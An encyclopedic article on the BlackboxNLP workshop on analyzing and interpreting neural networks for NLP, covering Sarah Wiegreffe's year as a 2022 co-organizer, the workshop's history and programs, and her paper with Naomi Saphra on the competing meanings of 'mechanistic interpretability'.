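# Sarah Wiegreffe and the BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks

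## What the BlackboxNLP workshop is

BlackboxNLP is a yearly scientific meeting about how neural networks that process language work internally. "NLP" stands for natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. The "black box" is the network: anyone can see its inputs and outputs, but the numbers in between are unlabeled. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. The workshop takes place alongside a large NLP conference, which has been EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing) in every year but one. Sarah Wiegreffe, an interpretability researcher now at the University of Maryland, co-organized the 2022 workshop and, as far as the available record shows, no other.

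### Why it began

Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University and Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg University held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in Brussels on November 1, 2018. By then, neural networks had within a few years become central to language and speech software. They were more accurate than earlier systems but, as Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen wrote in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), typically harder to understand. Older language software used symbols such as parse trees and logical formulas, which a person with basic training in linguistics could read. A neural network turns a sentence into long lists of numbers whose meanings nobody chose.

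The three organizers wanted to bring together people already trying to look inside neural networks, and to borrow from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. Their invited speakers covered much of that range. Yoav Goldberg spoke on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time; Graham Neubig on models with linguistic structure built in; and Leila Wehbe on language in human brains and in artificial networks.

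In *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*, Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi (2018) reported 76 submissions (their later report gives 75) and thanked the reviewers for taking on more papers than expected. More than 600 EMNLP attendees signed up for the workshop.

### Probing, input manipulation and explanation

Much of the work at the first workshop relied on probing. In probing, a researcher feeds sentences to a trained network, records the numbers it computes (its activations), and trains a small classifier to predict some property of each sentence from those numbers alone. If the classifier does well, the activations hold information about that property.

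Mario Giulianelli and four co-authors won the 2018 best paper award with a study of this type. They studied how a language model, a network trained to predict the next word, keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural until the verb arrives. They used a classifier to decode grammatical number from the model's internal states and traced when and where the information was present. They then used the classifier's mistakes to adjust the internal states toward the right answer, which also made the model better at predicting words. This second step is stronger evidence that the model uses the information, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

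Probing can mislead in another way. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported at the same workshop that classifiers could recover grammatical categories quite accurately from a network with random, untrained weights. They explained that even a random network preserves the identity of nearby words, and the classifier can learn the grammar from those on its own. Alishahi and colleagues concluded that a successful probe does not automatically prove that the network has learned syntax.

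In input manipulation, the researcher changes the text and observes how the network's performance changes, without touching the inside of the network. Anders Søgaard, Miryam de Lhoneux and Isabelle Augenstein changed the punctuation in text given to parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical links between words. They found that neural parsers were more sensitive to missing punctuation than the older generation of parsers. In related work, researchers trained networks on artificial languages simple enough to control completely. Two groups taught recurrent networks to match opening and closing brackets, and found that the networks handled short strings but generalized poorly to strings longer than those in training.

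Other contributors tried to produce explanations that a person could read. Madhumita Sushil, Simon Šuster and Walter Daelemans took a trained classifier and picked out the input features with the most weight. They marked each feature as counting for a label, against it, or neither, then derived a set of if-then-else rules that best reproduced the classifier's predictions. Later editions added the topic of free-text explanations, which give a reason for a model's answer in ordinary language.

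Some contributors had asked human annotators to judge explanations. Alishahi and colleagues, the workshop's first organizers, pointed out that an explanation a person finds reasonable may not describe what caused the model's decision. This problem applies to every kind of explanation. Suppose a model labels a film review negative and adds that the reviewer found the plot dull. That explanation may be sensible even if the model reacted only to the word "unfortunately". Interpretability researchers therefore distinguish plausible explanations, which sound right to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. Human approval measures plausibility, but testing faithfulness requires some access to what the model did.

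In 2018, researchers had not agreed on how to evaluate any of these methods. The organizers called this a major challenge for the immediate future and hoped for common benchmarks and shared tasks, in which teams work on the same problem with the same data and scoring. A first attempt, the "shared interpretation mission" of 2020, led to only one paper in the proceedings. A fuller one followed in 2025.

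### The four questions

The organizers' description of BlackboxNLP (2020) still had one question, about how to assess the representations and computations that a network learns. By the time of BlackboxNLP (2022) there were four, and the descriptions for 2023 through 2026 repeat them almost word for word. In paraphrase, with what each requires of a researcher:

1. How can we assess what representations and computations a model learns? This is the original question, and it calls for methods of measurement and for controls on them. Zhang and Bowman's random network is one such control.
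2. How can we define the properties an interpretable model should have, and measure how far existing models have them? Here the researcher has to turn a word like "faithful" into a definition precise enough to produce a score.
3. How can we build models that have more of these properties? The task is now design. In 2018 Yiding Hao and colleagues studied networks with an added stack, a simple memory whose use a researcher can watch directly. When the rest of the network was powerful enough, it left the stack underused, so adding a readable part did not guarantee a readable model.
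4. What can new or existing tools reveal about a system's inductive biases? An inductive bias is a tendency to favor some generalizations over others that fit the training data equally well. Shauli Ravfogel, Yoav Goldberg and Francis Tyers, for instance, trained recurrent networks to predict verb agreement in Basque and got much lower accuracy than earlier studies had reported for English. One possible reason, though not the only one, is that popular network designs suit English better.

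The topics under these questions have shifted with the field. The BlackboxNLP (2024) call for papers includes mechanistic interpretability, which in its narrow sense means explaining a network by the causal mechanisms inside it. Faithfulness is still a problem, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues list how to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model among the topics in *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025).

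### Format and size

BlackboxNLP normally fills one day of the host conference's program. BlackboxNLP (2023), in Singapore, was fairly typical. It ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., with two invited talks, eight short talks by authors, a poster session and a closing panel. Most authors present a poster, and the program committee picks a few to give talks. In 2020 the workshop was online because of the pandemic, and the organizers scheduled each talk twice so that people in any time zone could attend.

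Authors can submit in two main forms. An archival paper reports completed, unpublished research in up to eight pages plus references. It goes through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, and accepted papers appear in the proceedings in the ACL Anthology, the online library of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). An extended abstract is two pages long, may describe unfinished work or work that has already appeared elsewhere, and does not go through double-blind review. The 2018 proceedings included the abstracts, but later calls exclude them so that authors can still publish the work elsewhere. For 2026 the organizers added a track for papers of up to six pages that try to reproduce established results.

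Since 2020, the workshop has also let researchers present posters on Findings papers, which the main conference has accepted for its companion publication. It hosted 11 of these posters in 2021 (Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues, 2021) and 28 in 2022. The 2021 edition was the first to take archival papers through ACL Rolling Review, a central service that reviews a paper before its authors commit it to a venue.

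The archival part of the workshop has hardly grown. The first proceedings contain 33 archival papers. *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Alishahi, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) reported 31, and *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues, 2022) listed 37. In 2025 there were 28. Submissions rose from 76 in 2018 to 99 in 2025, and the workshop became harder to get into. The 2018 program had 55 contributed talks and posters, equal to about seven in ten submissions, while in 2025 the organizers accepted 57 contributions of all kinds, fewer than six in ten. Submission numbers for the years in between are less certain. The 2022 introduction also gives 76, but in a sentence copied almost word for word from the 2018 introduction, so the number may not have been updated.

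### What organizers do, and who they have been

Organizers propose workshops like BlackboxNLP, and the conferences choose which to accept. The BlackboxNLP (2026) site announced in March of that year that EMNLP had accepted the workshop. Under ACL's *Second Joint Call for Workshop Proposals*, which covered the 2019 conferences, the organizers of an accepted workshop publicize it, handle the reviewing of submissions, produce the proceedings, organize and run the meeting, and help make sure that participants know the anti-harassment policy. According to the same call, three conferences pooled their workshop proposals for 2019, and the workshop chairs divided them up, taking the proposers' preferences into account. BlackboxNLP went to the ACL annual meeting in Florence that year instead of EMNLP.

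The workshop's organizers recruit a program committee, often of several dozen people, to review the submissions. Wiegreffe served on that committee in 2020 and became an organizer two years later. The proceedings list the organizers as editors, which does not mean that they wrote the papers. Wiegreffe is listed this way in Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues (2022), *Proceedings of the Fifth BlackboxNLP Workshop*.

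| Year | Host and place | Organizers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EMNLP, Brussels | Linzen, Chrupała, Alishahi |
| 2019 | ACL, Florence | Linzen, Chrupała, Belinkov, Hupkes |
| 2020 | EMNLP, online | Alishahi, Belinkov, Chrupała, Hupkes, Pinter, Sajjad |
| 2021 | EMNLP, Punta Cana | Bastings, Belinkov, Dupoux, Giulianelli, Hupkes, Pinter, Sajjad |
| 2022 | EMNLP, Abu Dhabi and online | Bastings, Belinkov, Elazar, Hupkes, Saphra, Wiegreffe |
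| 2023 | EMNLP, Singapore | Belinkov, Hao, Jumelet, Kim, McCarthy, Mohebbi |
| 2024 | EMNLP, Miami | Belinkov, Kim, Jumelet, Mohebbi, Mueller, Chen |
| 2025 | EMNLP, Suzhou | Belinkov, Mueller, Kim, Mohebbi, Chen, Arad, Sarti |
| 2026 | EMNLP, Budapest | Sarti, Mohebbi, Tutek, Arad, Feldhus, Chen, Mueller, Belinkov |

The organizers named for 2019 and 2024 are the proceedings' editors, as listed in Linzen, Chrupała and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2019 ACL Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2019) and Belinkov, Kim and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2024). These should be the right names, since the separate lists of editors and organizers for 2022, 2023 and 2025 match. The 2026 names come from BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026).

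Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel has helped organize every edition since 2019. Belinkov was not a founder, but served on the program committee in 2018 and became an organizer with the second edition, according to the organizer biographies on the 2020 and 2022 sites. Nobody else in the table has organized more than four editions. Of the 24 people in it, seven organized one edition between 2021 and 2023 and none since: Emmanuel Dupoux, Mario Giulianelli, Yanai Elazar, Naomi Saphra, Sophie Hao, Arya McCarthy and Wiegreffe.

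## Wiegreffe's year as co-organizer, 2022

### Reviewer, organizer, reviewer

Wiegreffe's own CV is the best evidence that she organized BlackboxNLP only once. The February 2025 version lists her as an organizer for 2022 alone and as a reviewer for 2020, 2021 and 2023. Consistent with this, the workshop's records list her on the program committee in BlackboxNLP (2020) and BlackboxNLP (2021), both times with Georgia Tech as her affiliation, and in the 2023 volume of *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*.

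Wiegreffe's CV from early 2025 can't show what she did later, but she is not on the public organizer lists for 2025 or 2026. She is also not listed as a reviewer in *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, the 2025 proceedings. For 2024, her CV lists a paper she presented at the workshop but no organizing or reviewing.

Three of the six organizers in 2022 were new, and all three had already reviewed for the workshop: Naomi Saphra in 2020, Yanai Elazar in 2021, and Wiegreffe in both years. Only Yonatan Belinkov stayed on as an organizer in 2023, while Elazar, Saphra, Wiegreffe and Dieuwke Hupkes went back to reviewing. Wiegreffe's return to reviewing after one year as an organizer was therefore normal for this group and doesn't suggest that she lost interest.

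### A new postdoc among six organizers

Wiegreffe changed jobs while the six were preparing the workshop. In the summer of 2022 she defended her PhD in computer science at Georgia Tech, where Mark Riedl was her advisor. That fall she started as a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), where she had interned twice. Separately from the workshop, she was also an area chair for the main EMNLP conference that year, overseeing the review of a batch of papers.

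According to her biography on the 2022 BlackboxNLP site, she studied how faithful the explanations that networks produce are and how acceptable people find them, and had lately concentrated on free-text explanations. The two standards roughly match the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations that had concerned the workshop's founders. Her publications up to then were on the same subject. In 2019 she and Yuval Pinter published *Attention is not not Explanation*, a contribution to a dispute over whether attention weights, the numbers that set how heavily a network draws on each word of its input, explain its output. In 2021 she published a paper with Ana Marasović and Noah Smith on how closely a model's answers are associated with its written reasons, and in 2022 she published another on getting models to write explanations from only a few examples.

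The other organizers had different specialties. Jasmijn Bastings of Google worked on interpretable models and on saliency methods, which score how much each input word mattered. Belinkov, at the Technion, studied the interpretability and robustness of language models. Elazar, a postdoc at AI2 like Wiegreffe, had studied how models encode demographic and linguistic information. Hupkes, at Meta, worked on how networks generalize and learn grammar. Saphra, at New York University, worked on how linguistic structure emerges during training. Of the six organizers' biographies, only Wiegreffe's mentions free-text explanations.

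Very little of the organizing can be traced to one person. ACL's *BlackBoxNLP Workshop at EMNLP 2022* (2022), a reminder of the submission deadline, lists Wiegreffe as the contact, next to "BlackBoxNLP 2022 Organizers". That is the only individual duty on record for her, and authors were to send their questions to an address that all the organizers shared. No public source shows which organizer invited which speaker or decided on which paper, so there is no evidence that Wiegreffe chose the talk on free-text explanations described below.

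In January 2020, Wiegreffe gave a talk at the University of Southern California titled "BlackBox NLP: What are we looking for, and where do we stand?" Her *Selected Honors & Awards* lists it as an invited talk. It shared the workshop's name but was otherwise unconnected to it.

### The program of December 8

The fifth BlackboxNLP took place on December 8, 2022, in Abu Dhabi and online. The day was long even by the workshop's standards, starting with an online poster session at 8 a.m. and scheduled to end with closing remarks at 7 p.m. The program also included three keynotes, four short talks, an on-site poster session and a second online poster session.

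The 2022 volume of *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* gives 76 submissions, the number that may be left over from the 2018 introduction. The count of accepted work is more secure:

| Part of the program | Number |
|---|---|
| Keynotes | 3 |
| Talks on archival papers | 4 |
| Posters on archival papers | 33 |
| Posters on extended abstracts | 13 |
| Posters on Findings papers | 28 |

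More than a third of the 74 posters presented Findings papers, which the workshop had not selected for publication. The next year's workshop was smaller, with 66 submissions, 29 archival papers, 17 abstracts and 19 Findings papers.

About 80 people reviewed the submissions. Papers to be reviewed by the workshop itself were due by September 7, and the organizers promised decisions by October 9, which left about a month for reviews and decisions. In their introduction, the organizers thanked the reviewers for good work "in a very short period of time". They also thanked Google, the sponsor, whose money had helped some participants attend.

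Neither the 2022 call for papers nor the program includes a shared task. The 2020 organizers had tried one but got little response.

### Three keynotes

Lena Voita, who was joining Facebook AI Research, spoke about what researchers can learn by studying the training of a neural machine translation network from the inside and the outside. From the inside, she looked at how the network balances the sentence it has to translate with the part of the translation it has already written. A network that relied only on the latter could write fluently but ignore the original. From the outside, she examined translations the network produced at different points in its training to see which skills it had acquired.

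She found that the neural network's training goes through stages that match the components of older statistical translation systems. One component judged whether the output was good text in the target language, another translated individual words, and a third put the words in the right order. Nobody built these components into the neural network, yet it concentrated on the same three skills during training. Examining the network from inside and outside both showed this process, which is useful evidence because a pattern found by only one method may come from the method.

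Catherine Olsson, a research engineer at the AI company Anthropic, spoke on induction heads, small parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. She hypothesized that they account for most of a model's "in-context learning", the way its predictions improve as it processes more of a text. Her central observation was that induction heads form at the same point in training at which in-context learning suddenly gets much better. The change appears as a bump in the curve of the model's training error.

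In their abstract, Olsson and her co-authors describe their evidence for the hypothesis as "preliminary and indirect". They had strong causal evidence for small models made only of attention layers, but the evidence for larger models, which also contain other kinds of layers, was correlational. The evidence was therefore weaker for the models closer to the ones people use.

David Bau of Northeastern University asked whether people can understand a large network well enough to reprogram it by hand. The usual way to change what a model has learned is to train it further on new examples, which adjusts many of its parameters without anyone knowing what each change does. In Bau's alternative, direct model editing, the researcher finds the parameters that store a particular association and rewrites them. The researcher finds them through causal mediation analysis, which involves changing something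 inside the network and measuring how much of the effect on the output passes through it. Bau presented ROME, which edits single facts in GPT models, and its successor, MEMIT, which he suggested might scale far better than further training. He also showed edits to networks that generate images.

Suppose someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit hasn't generalized if the model gives the new answer only to one exact wording of the question, and it wasn't specific if the model now places the Louvre in Rome as well. Bau described a trade-off between these two failures. This limits what researchers can conclude from a successful edit, because a model that gives the desired answer to one question may have changed in other ways that nobody tested.

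The choice of speakers differs from earlier years. In 2020, two of the three keynotes compared language models with human language processing. Roger Levy of MIT spoke on models that process language as people do, and Idan Blank of UCLA spoke on networks and the brain. None of the 2022 keynotes made that comparison. Bau was known for studies of neurons in vision networks, and Olsson came from a company and presented work that she called mechanistic interpretability, a term that was missing from the topics in the 2022 call but appeared in the 2023 list. Three speakers are a small sample, and the choice also depends on who is free to travel in December. Still, two of the three keynote speakers were asking which parts of a network produce its behavior, while most contributors were still asking what information it holds. Of the 37 archival papers, eight have "probe", "probes" or "probing" in the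 title, and just one has "causal".

### What the papers found

Jenny Kunz, Martin Jirenius, Oskar Holmström and Marco Kuhlmann gave the first of the four talks, on free-text explanations. They worked with natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and commonsense question answering, in which it picks answers to questions that require everyday knowledge. They report two experiments in their abstract, published in Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Fifth BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks* (2022).

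In one, the researchers trained models to answer using "gold" explanations, the reference explanations that come with the data. The models learned to rely on these explanations, and on the harder task, question answering, they failed when another model wrote the explanations at test time. Further training on generated explanations helped because it taught the models to tell reliable from unreliable information in an explanation.

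The other experiment compared a model that only wrote explanations with a "self-rationalizing" model that gave an answer and an explanation together. The first model's explanations scored better on validity, factual correctness and similarity to the gold explanations, but they were no more useful to a classifier that had to work out the right answer from them. The self-rationalizing model made things up more often, which lowered most of its scores, but Kunz and colleagues suggest that some of the invented material gave the classifier useful context.

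The ratings did not predict whether the explanations helped, which is a problem for anyone who evaluates explanations by asking people to rate them. Usefulness is not necessarily the better measure, because an explanation can help a second model reach the right answer and still misdescribe how the first model reached it. The experiment therefore did not test whether the explanations were faithful.

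Nicola De Cao, Leon Schmid, Ivan Titov and Hupkes, one of the organizers, started from a weakness of probing that had been a concern at the workshop since 2018. Probing can find information that a network contains but never uses. They wanted to find a small set of neurons, the individual units of a network, that cause a particular behavior. They could not intervene on every possible set to see which one changes the model's next-word probabilities, because *n* neurons form 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sets, which is more than 10<sup>30</sup> for only 100 neurons.

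They solved this by making the search gradual. Each neuron has a switch that determines whether the researchers intervene on it. During the search, the switches can take values between off and on, so the computer can improve them all together in small steps, much as it trains a network. A penalty on the number of active switches (an L0 term) pushes most of them to off and leaves a small, definite set.

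The authors tried this on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and on two behaviors: matching a verb to a singular or plural subject, and gender bias. The method was fast and found better sets of neurons than two established alternatives. In each case, a small group of neurons produced the effect and had no other role that the authors could detect. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, but the finding may not hold for transformers, the different and usually much larger design behind most leading language models by 2022.

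Another of the four talks covered work by Digvijay Ingle and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa, a widely used transformer, to classify sentences from only 8 to 64 examples per category. They found that this training changed the later layers a great deal but barely changed the early ones, so they tried freezing the first half of the layers. Across six standard tests, this cut the training time and raised a common accuracy score by up to 8%.

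Some contributors checked the workshop's own methods, as others had in earlier years. Mughilan Muthupari and colleagues noted that random word representations do as well as trained ones on certain tasks, which recalls the random network of 2018, and tried to find where in the system learning takes place. Sunit Bhattacharya, Vilém Zouhar and Ondřej Bojar warned against probing with sentences built from templates, because a classifier can pick up superficial traces of the template instead of the property under study.

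Wiegreffe co-authored one of the workshop's posters, *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, with Kaige Xie, a Georgia Tech PhD student she was mentoring, and Riedl, her former advisor. Answering a multi-hop question, such as where the author of a certain book was born, takes several facts. The poster was one of the 28 on Findings papers, so the main conference had accepted the work, and Wiegreffe's role at the workshop had no bearing on its publication. Her fellow organizers Elazar and Hupkes also co-authored other contributions.

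### The Actionable Interpretability workshop

Wiegreffe later helped organize a workshop at ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. Her CV of February 2025 mentions two workshop proposals submitted to the conference. That summer she announced on her website that she was organizing the Actionable Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2025 in Vancouver.

As its title suggests, that workshop was about acting on what interpretability research finds. BlackboxNLP's questions are mainly about how to understand and measure what a model has learned, and a good answer need not change how anyone builds or uses models. The settings also differed, since ICML covers all of machine learning and BlackboxNLP has always met at language-processing conferences. The two aims overlap in practice. BlackboxNLP's 2022 program included Bau's edits and Ingle's frozen layers, which were both attempts to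 act on a finding.

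## What "mechanistic" means, and the divide between two communities

On November 15, 2024, Wiegreffe gave a talk at BlackboxNLP in Miami about the term "mechanistic interpretability", which had become very popular while its meaning grew less clear. The talk presented *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper she wrote with Naomi Saphra, an equal contributor and fellow organizer in 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that researchers use the term in four different ways, and that the confusion comes from a split between two groups who study the same language models. The paper is Wiegreffe's fullest public statement about the community around the workshop.

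One group is the NLP interpretability community, whose members come from natural language processing and the ACL conferences. The other is the mechanistic interpretability community, which formed later and mostly online. Many of its members took up interpretability because they worried about the dangers of advanced AI.

### Four definitions

1. **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network through causal mechanisms inside it. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). The researcher has to show that something between input and output makes a difference to the output, usually by changing it.
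2. **Broad technical:** any research that describes the inside of a model, meaning its activations or its weights, with or without evidence about causes.
3. **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by its lead authors, according to whether they entered the field through that community or have close ties to interpretability researchers at ACL.
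4. **Broad cultural:** all research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

Induction heads are a standard example of the narrow technical sense. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from one position in a text to another. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model can predict that B comes next, and two types of heads produce this prediction together. Previous-token heads add to each position a record of the token before it, so both B's have a record that they follow an A. At the final A, an induction head draws information from the two B's because they have this record, and makes B more likely as the next token. The letters can stand for any tokens, so if "Ms. Okafor" appears early in a text, the same heads help the model continue a later "Ms." with "Okafor".

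A researcher can check this account by replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text. If B becomes less likely, the head helped cause the prediction.

Some researchers want a stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads, the field's best-known example, would then no longer qualify, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out. A full explanation would also have to cover how the model identifies ABABA as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier B's to predicting another. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, classified induction heads differently in 2022, giving them as an example of an end-to-end circuit in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

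A probe without a causal check is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. Giulianelli and colleagues' study at the first BlackboxNLP comes much closer to the narrow technical sense, because they intervened on the model's internal states as well as probing them. The study appeared two years before anyone used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in public.

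Testing a model only through its inputs and outputs meets neither technical definition of "mechanistic." Such tests can show that a change in the input caused a change in the output, as when removing a comma causes a parser to make a new mistake, but they don't show the steps in between.

The hardest case involves activation patching and ROME, the method for editing facts that David Bau presented in his 2022 keynote. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that activation matters for the location. This tests the model's internals causally, so it meets the narrow technical definition of "mechanistic". ROME's creators used a version of activation patching to find where the model stores the fact they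 wanted to edit.

Nanda listed activation patching, which he credited to the ROME paper, among the core techniques of mechanistic interpretability, but put ROME itself under "Non-MI Techniques". Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this as a sign that the boundary had become untenable. The label is defensible for ROME's editing step, which is meant to change a model rather than explain it, but the paper's use of patching to locate a fact in the model is as mechanistic as any other use of patching.

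Applied to all five cases, the definitions give these results:

| Research | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes, but disputed under the end-to-end version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probe without a causal check | No | Yes | Depends on the authors | Yes |
| Input-output testing | No | No | Depends on the authors | Yes |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | Depends on the authors | Yes |
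| ROME | Yes for finding the fact, unclear for the edit | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

### From image networks to language models

Chris Olah coined the term while working on networks that classify images. He first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers. At the time, most people who explained image classifiers used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to the result. Many researchers had come to distrust these maps. In a post that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah recalls that the maps had disappointed a senior colleague at Google Brain so much that the colleague dismissed interpretability altogether. Because Olah was instead working out which algorithms a network's weights implement, he wanted a name that would persuade such skeptics to reconsider.

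Saphra and Wiegreffe write that this approach was new and important in computer vision. The contrast made less sense in NLP, where researchers occasionally borrowed saliency methods but relied more on probing, attention maps, the geometry of a model's representations, and the study of single neurons. NLP researchers also had an established community. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, BlackboxNLP immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and in 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

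Vision researchers had little reason to notice work in NLP. Saphra had found that, in the 2020 proceedings of the machine learning conference ICML, over three times as many papers cited the leading vision conference CVPR as cited any ACL conference.

In 2021 the researchers behind Olah's series, some of whom had moved to Anthropic, turned to language models. They compared their work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program into source code that a person can read. They were now studying the same type of model as the NLP researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the two groups also had largely the same aims and methods, but acknowledge that the work on induction heads was an advance. Earlier researchers had described what individual attention heads did, while this work explained how pairs of heads interact.

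### A second community and its critics

Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI alignment opposed publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities.

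Other sources support this part of the history. In November 2022, three weeks before that year's BlackboxNLP, the AI company Conjecture published *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, a summary of discussions among researchers in the field. It names five organizations whose researchers took part, none of them a university: Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's most accessible introductions as scattered across blogs and lists.

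Many NLP researchers didn't know the forums existed, so forum users could easily mistake their absence for a lack of interest. When mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the papers repeated old work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when "we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a longtime BlackboxNLP organizer, wrote in 2023 that one paper ignored about five years of research on its subject.

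A few posts from one side are weak evidence for the complaint, but the research also gives it some support. For example, Nanda credited activation patching to the 2022 ROME paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. One of these, by Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts, is in the proceedings of the third BlackboxNLP workshop.

Sparse autoencoders are a less clear-cut case. These networks re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" at a time, ideally ones that a person can interpret. They became a major topic in mechanistic interpretability in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders share the weakness of probes, since only a causal intervention can show whether the model uses a feature. NLP researchers had learned this about probes years earlier. Sparse autoencoders differ from most probes,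 which look for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance, but their users could still have expected the problem.

The two authors belong to the NLP side by their own rule, so they are not neutral, and their history covers events that were barely two years old. However, they thanked Olah and Nanda for discussion and feedback, and they credit the mechanistic interpretability community with making the whole field popular.

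They attribute the broad cultural sense to that popularity. Students were asking to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for it. Both gave NLP researchers good reasons to adopt the label for work they were already doing.

Wiegreffe had already argued about terminology in the dispute over attention weights, which was partly about whether an explanation has to be faithful to count as one. Saphra and Wiegreffe think researchers usually settle such questions by talking at the same conferences and workshops. "Mechanistic" was different because the word had come to mark group membership, and the two groups seldom met.

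### Nanda's view, then and now

Nanda had written in his glossary that mechanistic interpretability was arguably a branch of the wider study of model internals, and that its researchers more often took one model and one task and tried to understand them fully. One such task is to work out who receives the milk when John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle away. An NLP researcher might test whether a model's activations hold the answer across thousands of sentences, while a mechanistic interpretability researcher would be more likely to trace the attention heads that produce it.

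He also wrote that the field felt distinct in its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence its members cared about, but warned that he was biased and that its borders were fuzzy. Saphra and Wiegreffe take this passage as a retreat from a technical definition. That is a little unfair, because the same glossary defines the field as reverse engineering networks into algorithms that people can understand. Taste also affects which questions researchers ask and how much proof they demand.

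Since then, Nanda's position has moved closer to the older field. In July 2025, when he was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, he told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique his glossary had listed as non-mechanistic. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's shift from ambitious reverse engineering to work that it can test on practical tasks. He is only one researcher, but an influential one, and he has loosened both the goal and the choice of methods that used to distinguish his field.

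### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Some later authors have tried to keep a strict meaning for the term. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites the debate and proposes four conditions for a mechanistic explanation, which a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), sets out. The explanation must be about the network itself rather than the larger system around it, refer to real entities inside the network ("ontic"), make predictions that a test could refute, and give a continuous, step-by-step causal chain.

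A probe without a causal check fails the last condition, and an account of induction heads that leaves gaps in the causal chain might fail it too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that research outside their definition can still be useful. Their proposal would make the term precise only for people who adopt it, and it would exclude much of the mechanistic interpretability community's work.

The demand for complete explanations is still hard to meet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most current methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a behavior, explain how the model produces one particular token. Researchers often can't tell whether the computation they have found is sufficient or just one of several that contribute.

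Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that philosophers can help clarify the field's concepts. Their co-author Anders Søgaard also co-wrote the study of punctuation at the first BlackboxNLP.

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a more hopeful history, in which the clash led to productive dialogue and encouraged both communities to re-evaluate and combine their methods. It also states that academics have not broadly adopted the term "mechanistic", which conflicts with Saphra and Wiegreffe's claim that NLP researchers increasingly embrace it.

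### The workshop's own record

BlackboxNLP's topic lists support Saphra and Wiegreffe on this point, at least for one group of academics. Mechanistic interpretability is not among the eight topics in the *Proceedings of the Workshop* (2022), even though Olsson gave a keynote that year. It is one of the eight in the *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023) and has stayed on the list since.

The 2023 organizers also ended the day with an hour-long panel on mechanistic interpretability and, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, invited researchers from that community to bridge the gap. Belinkov had already publicly urged them to submit papers to ACL conferences and workshops. Nanda conceded on the panel that his community's new efforts to publish at machine learning conferences had not extended to specialized NLP venues. ACL's policy on preprints (papers posted before review) had also discouraged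 these researchers from submitting, but ACL has since changed it.

The same workshop showed some signs of contact between the two communities. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg gave one of the eight short talks, and Antoine Bosselut, an NLP academic, used "mechanistic interpretability" in the title of his keynote.

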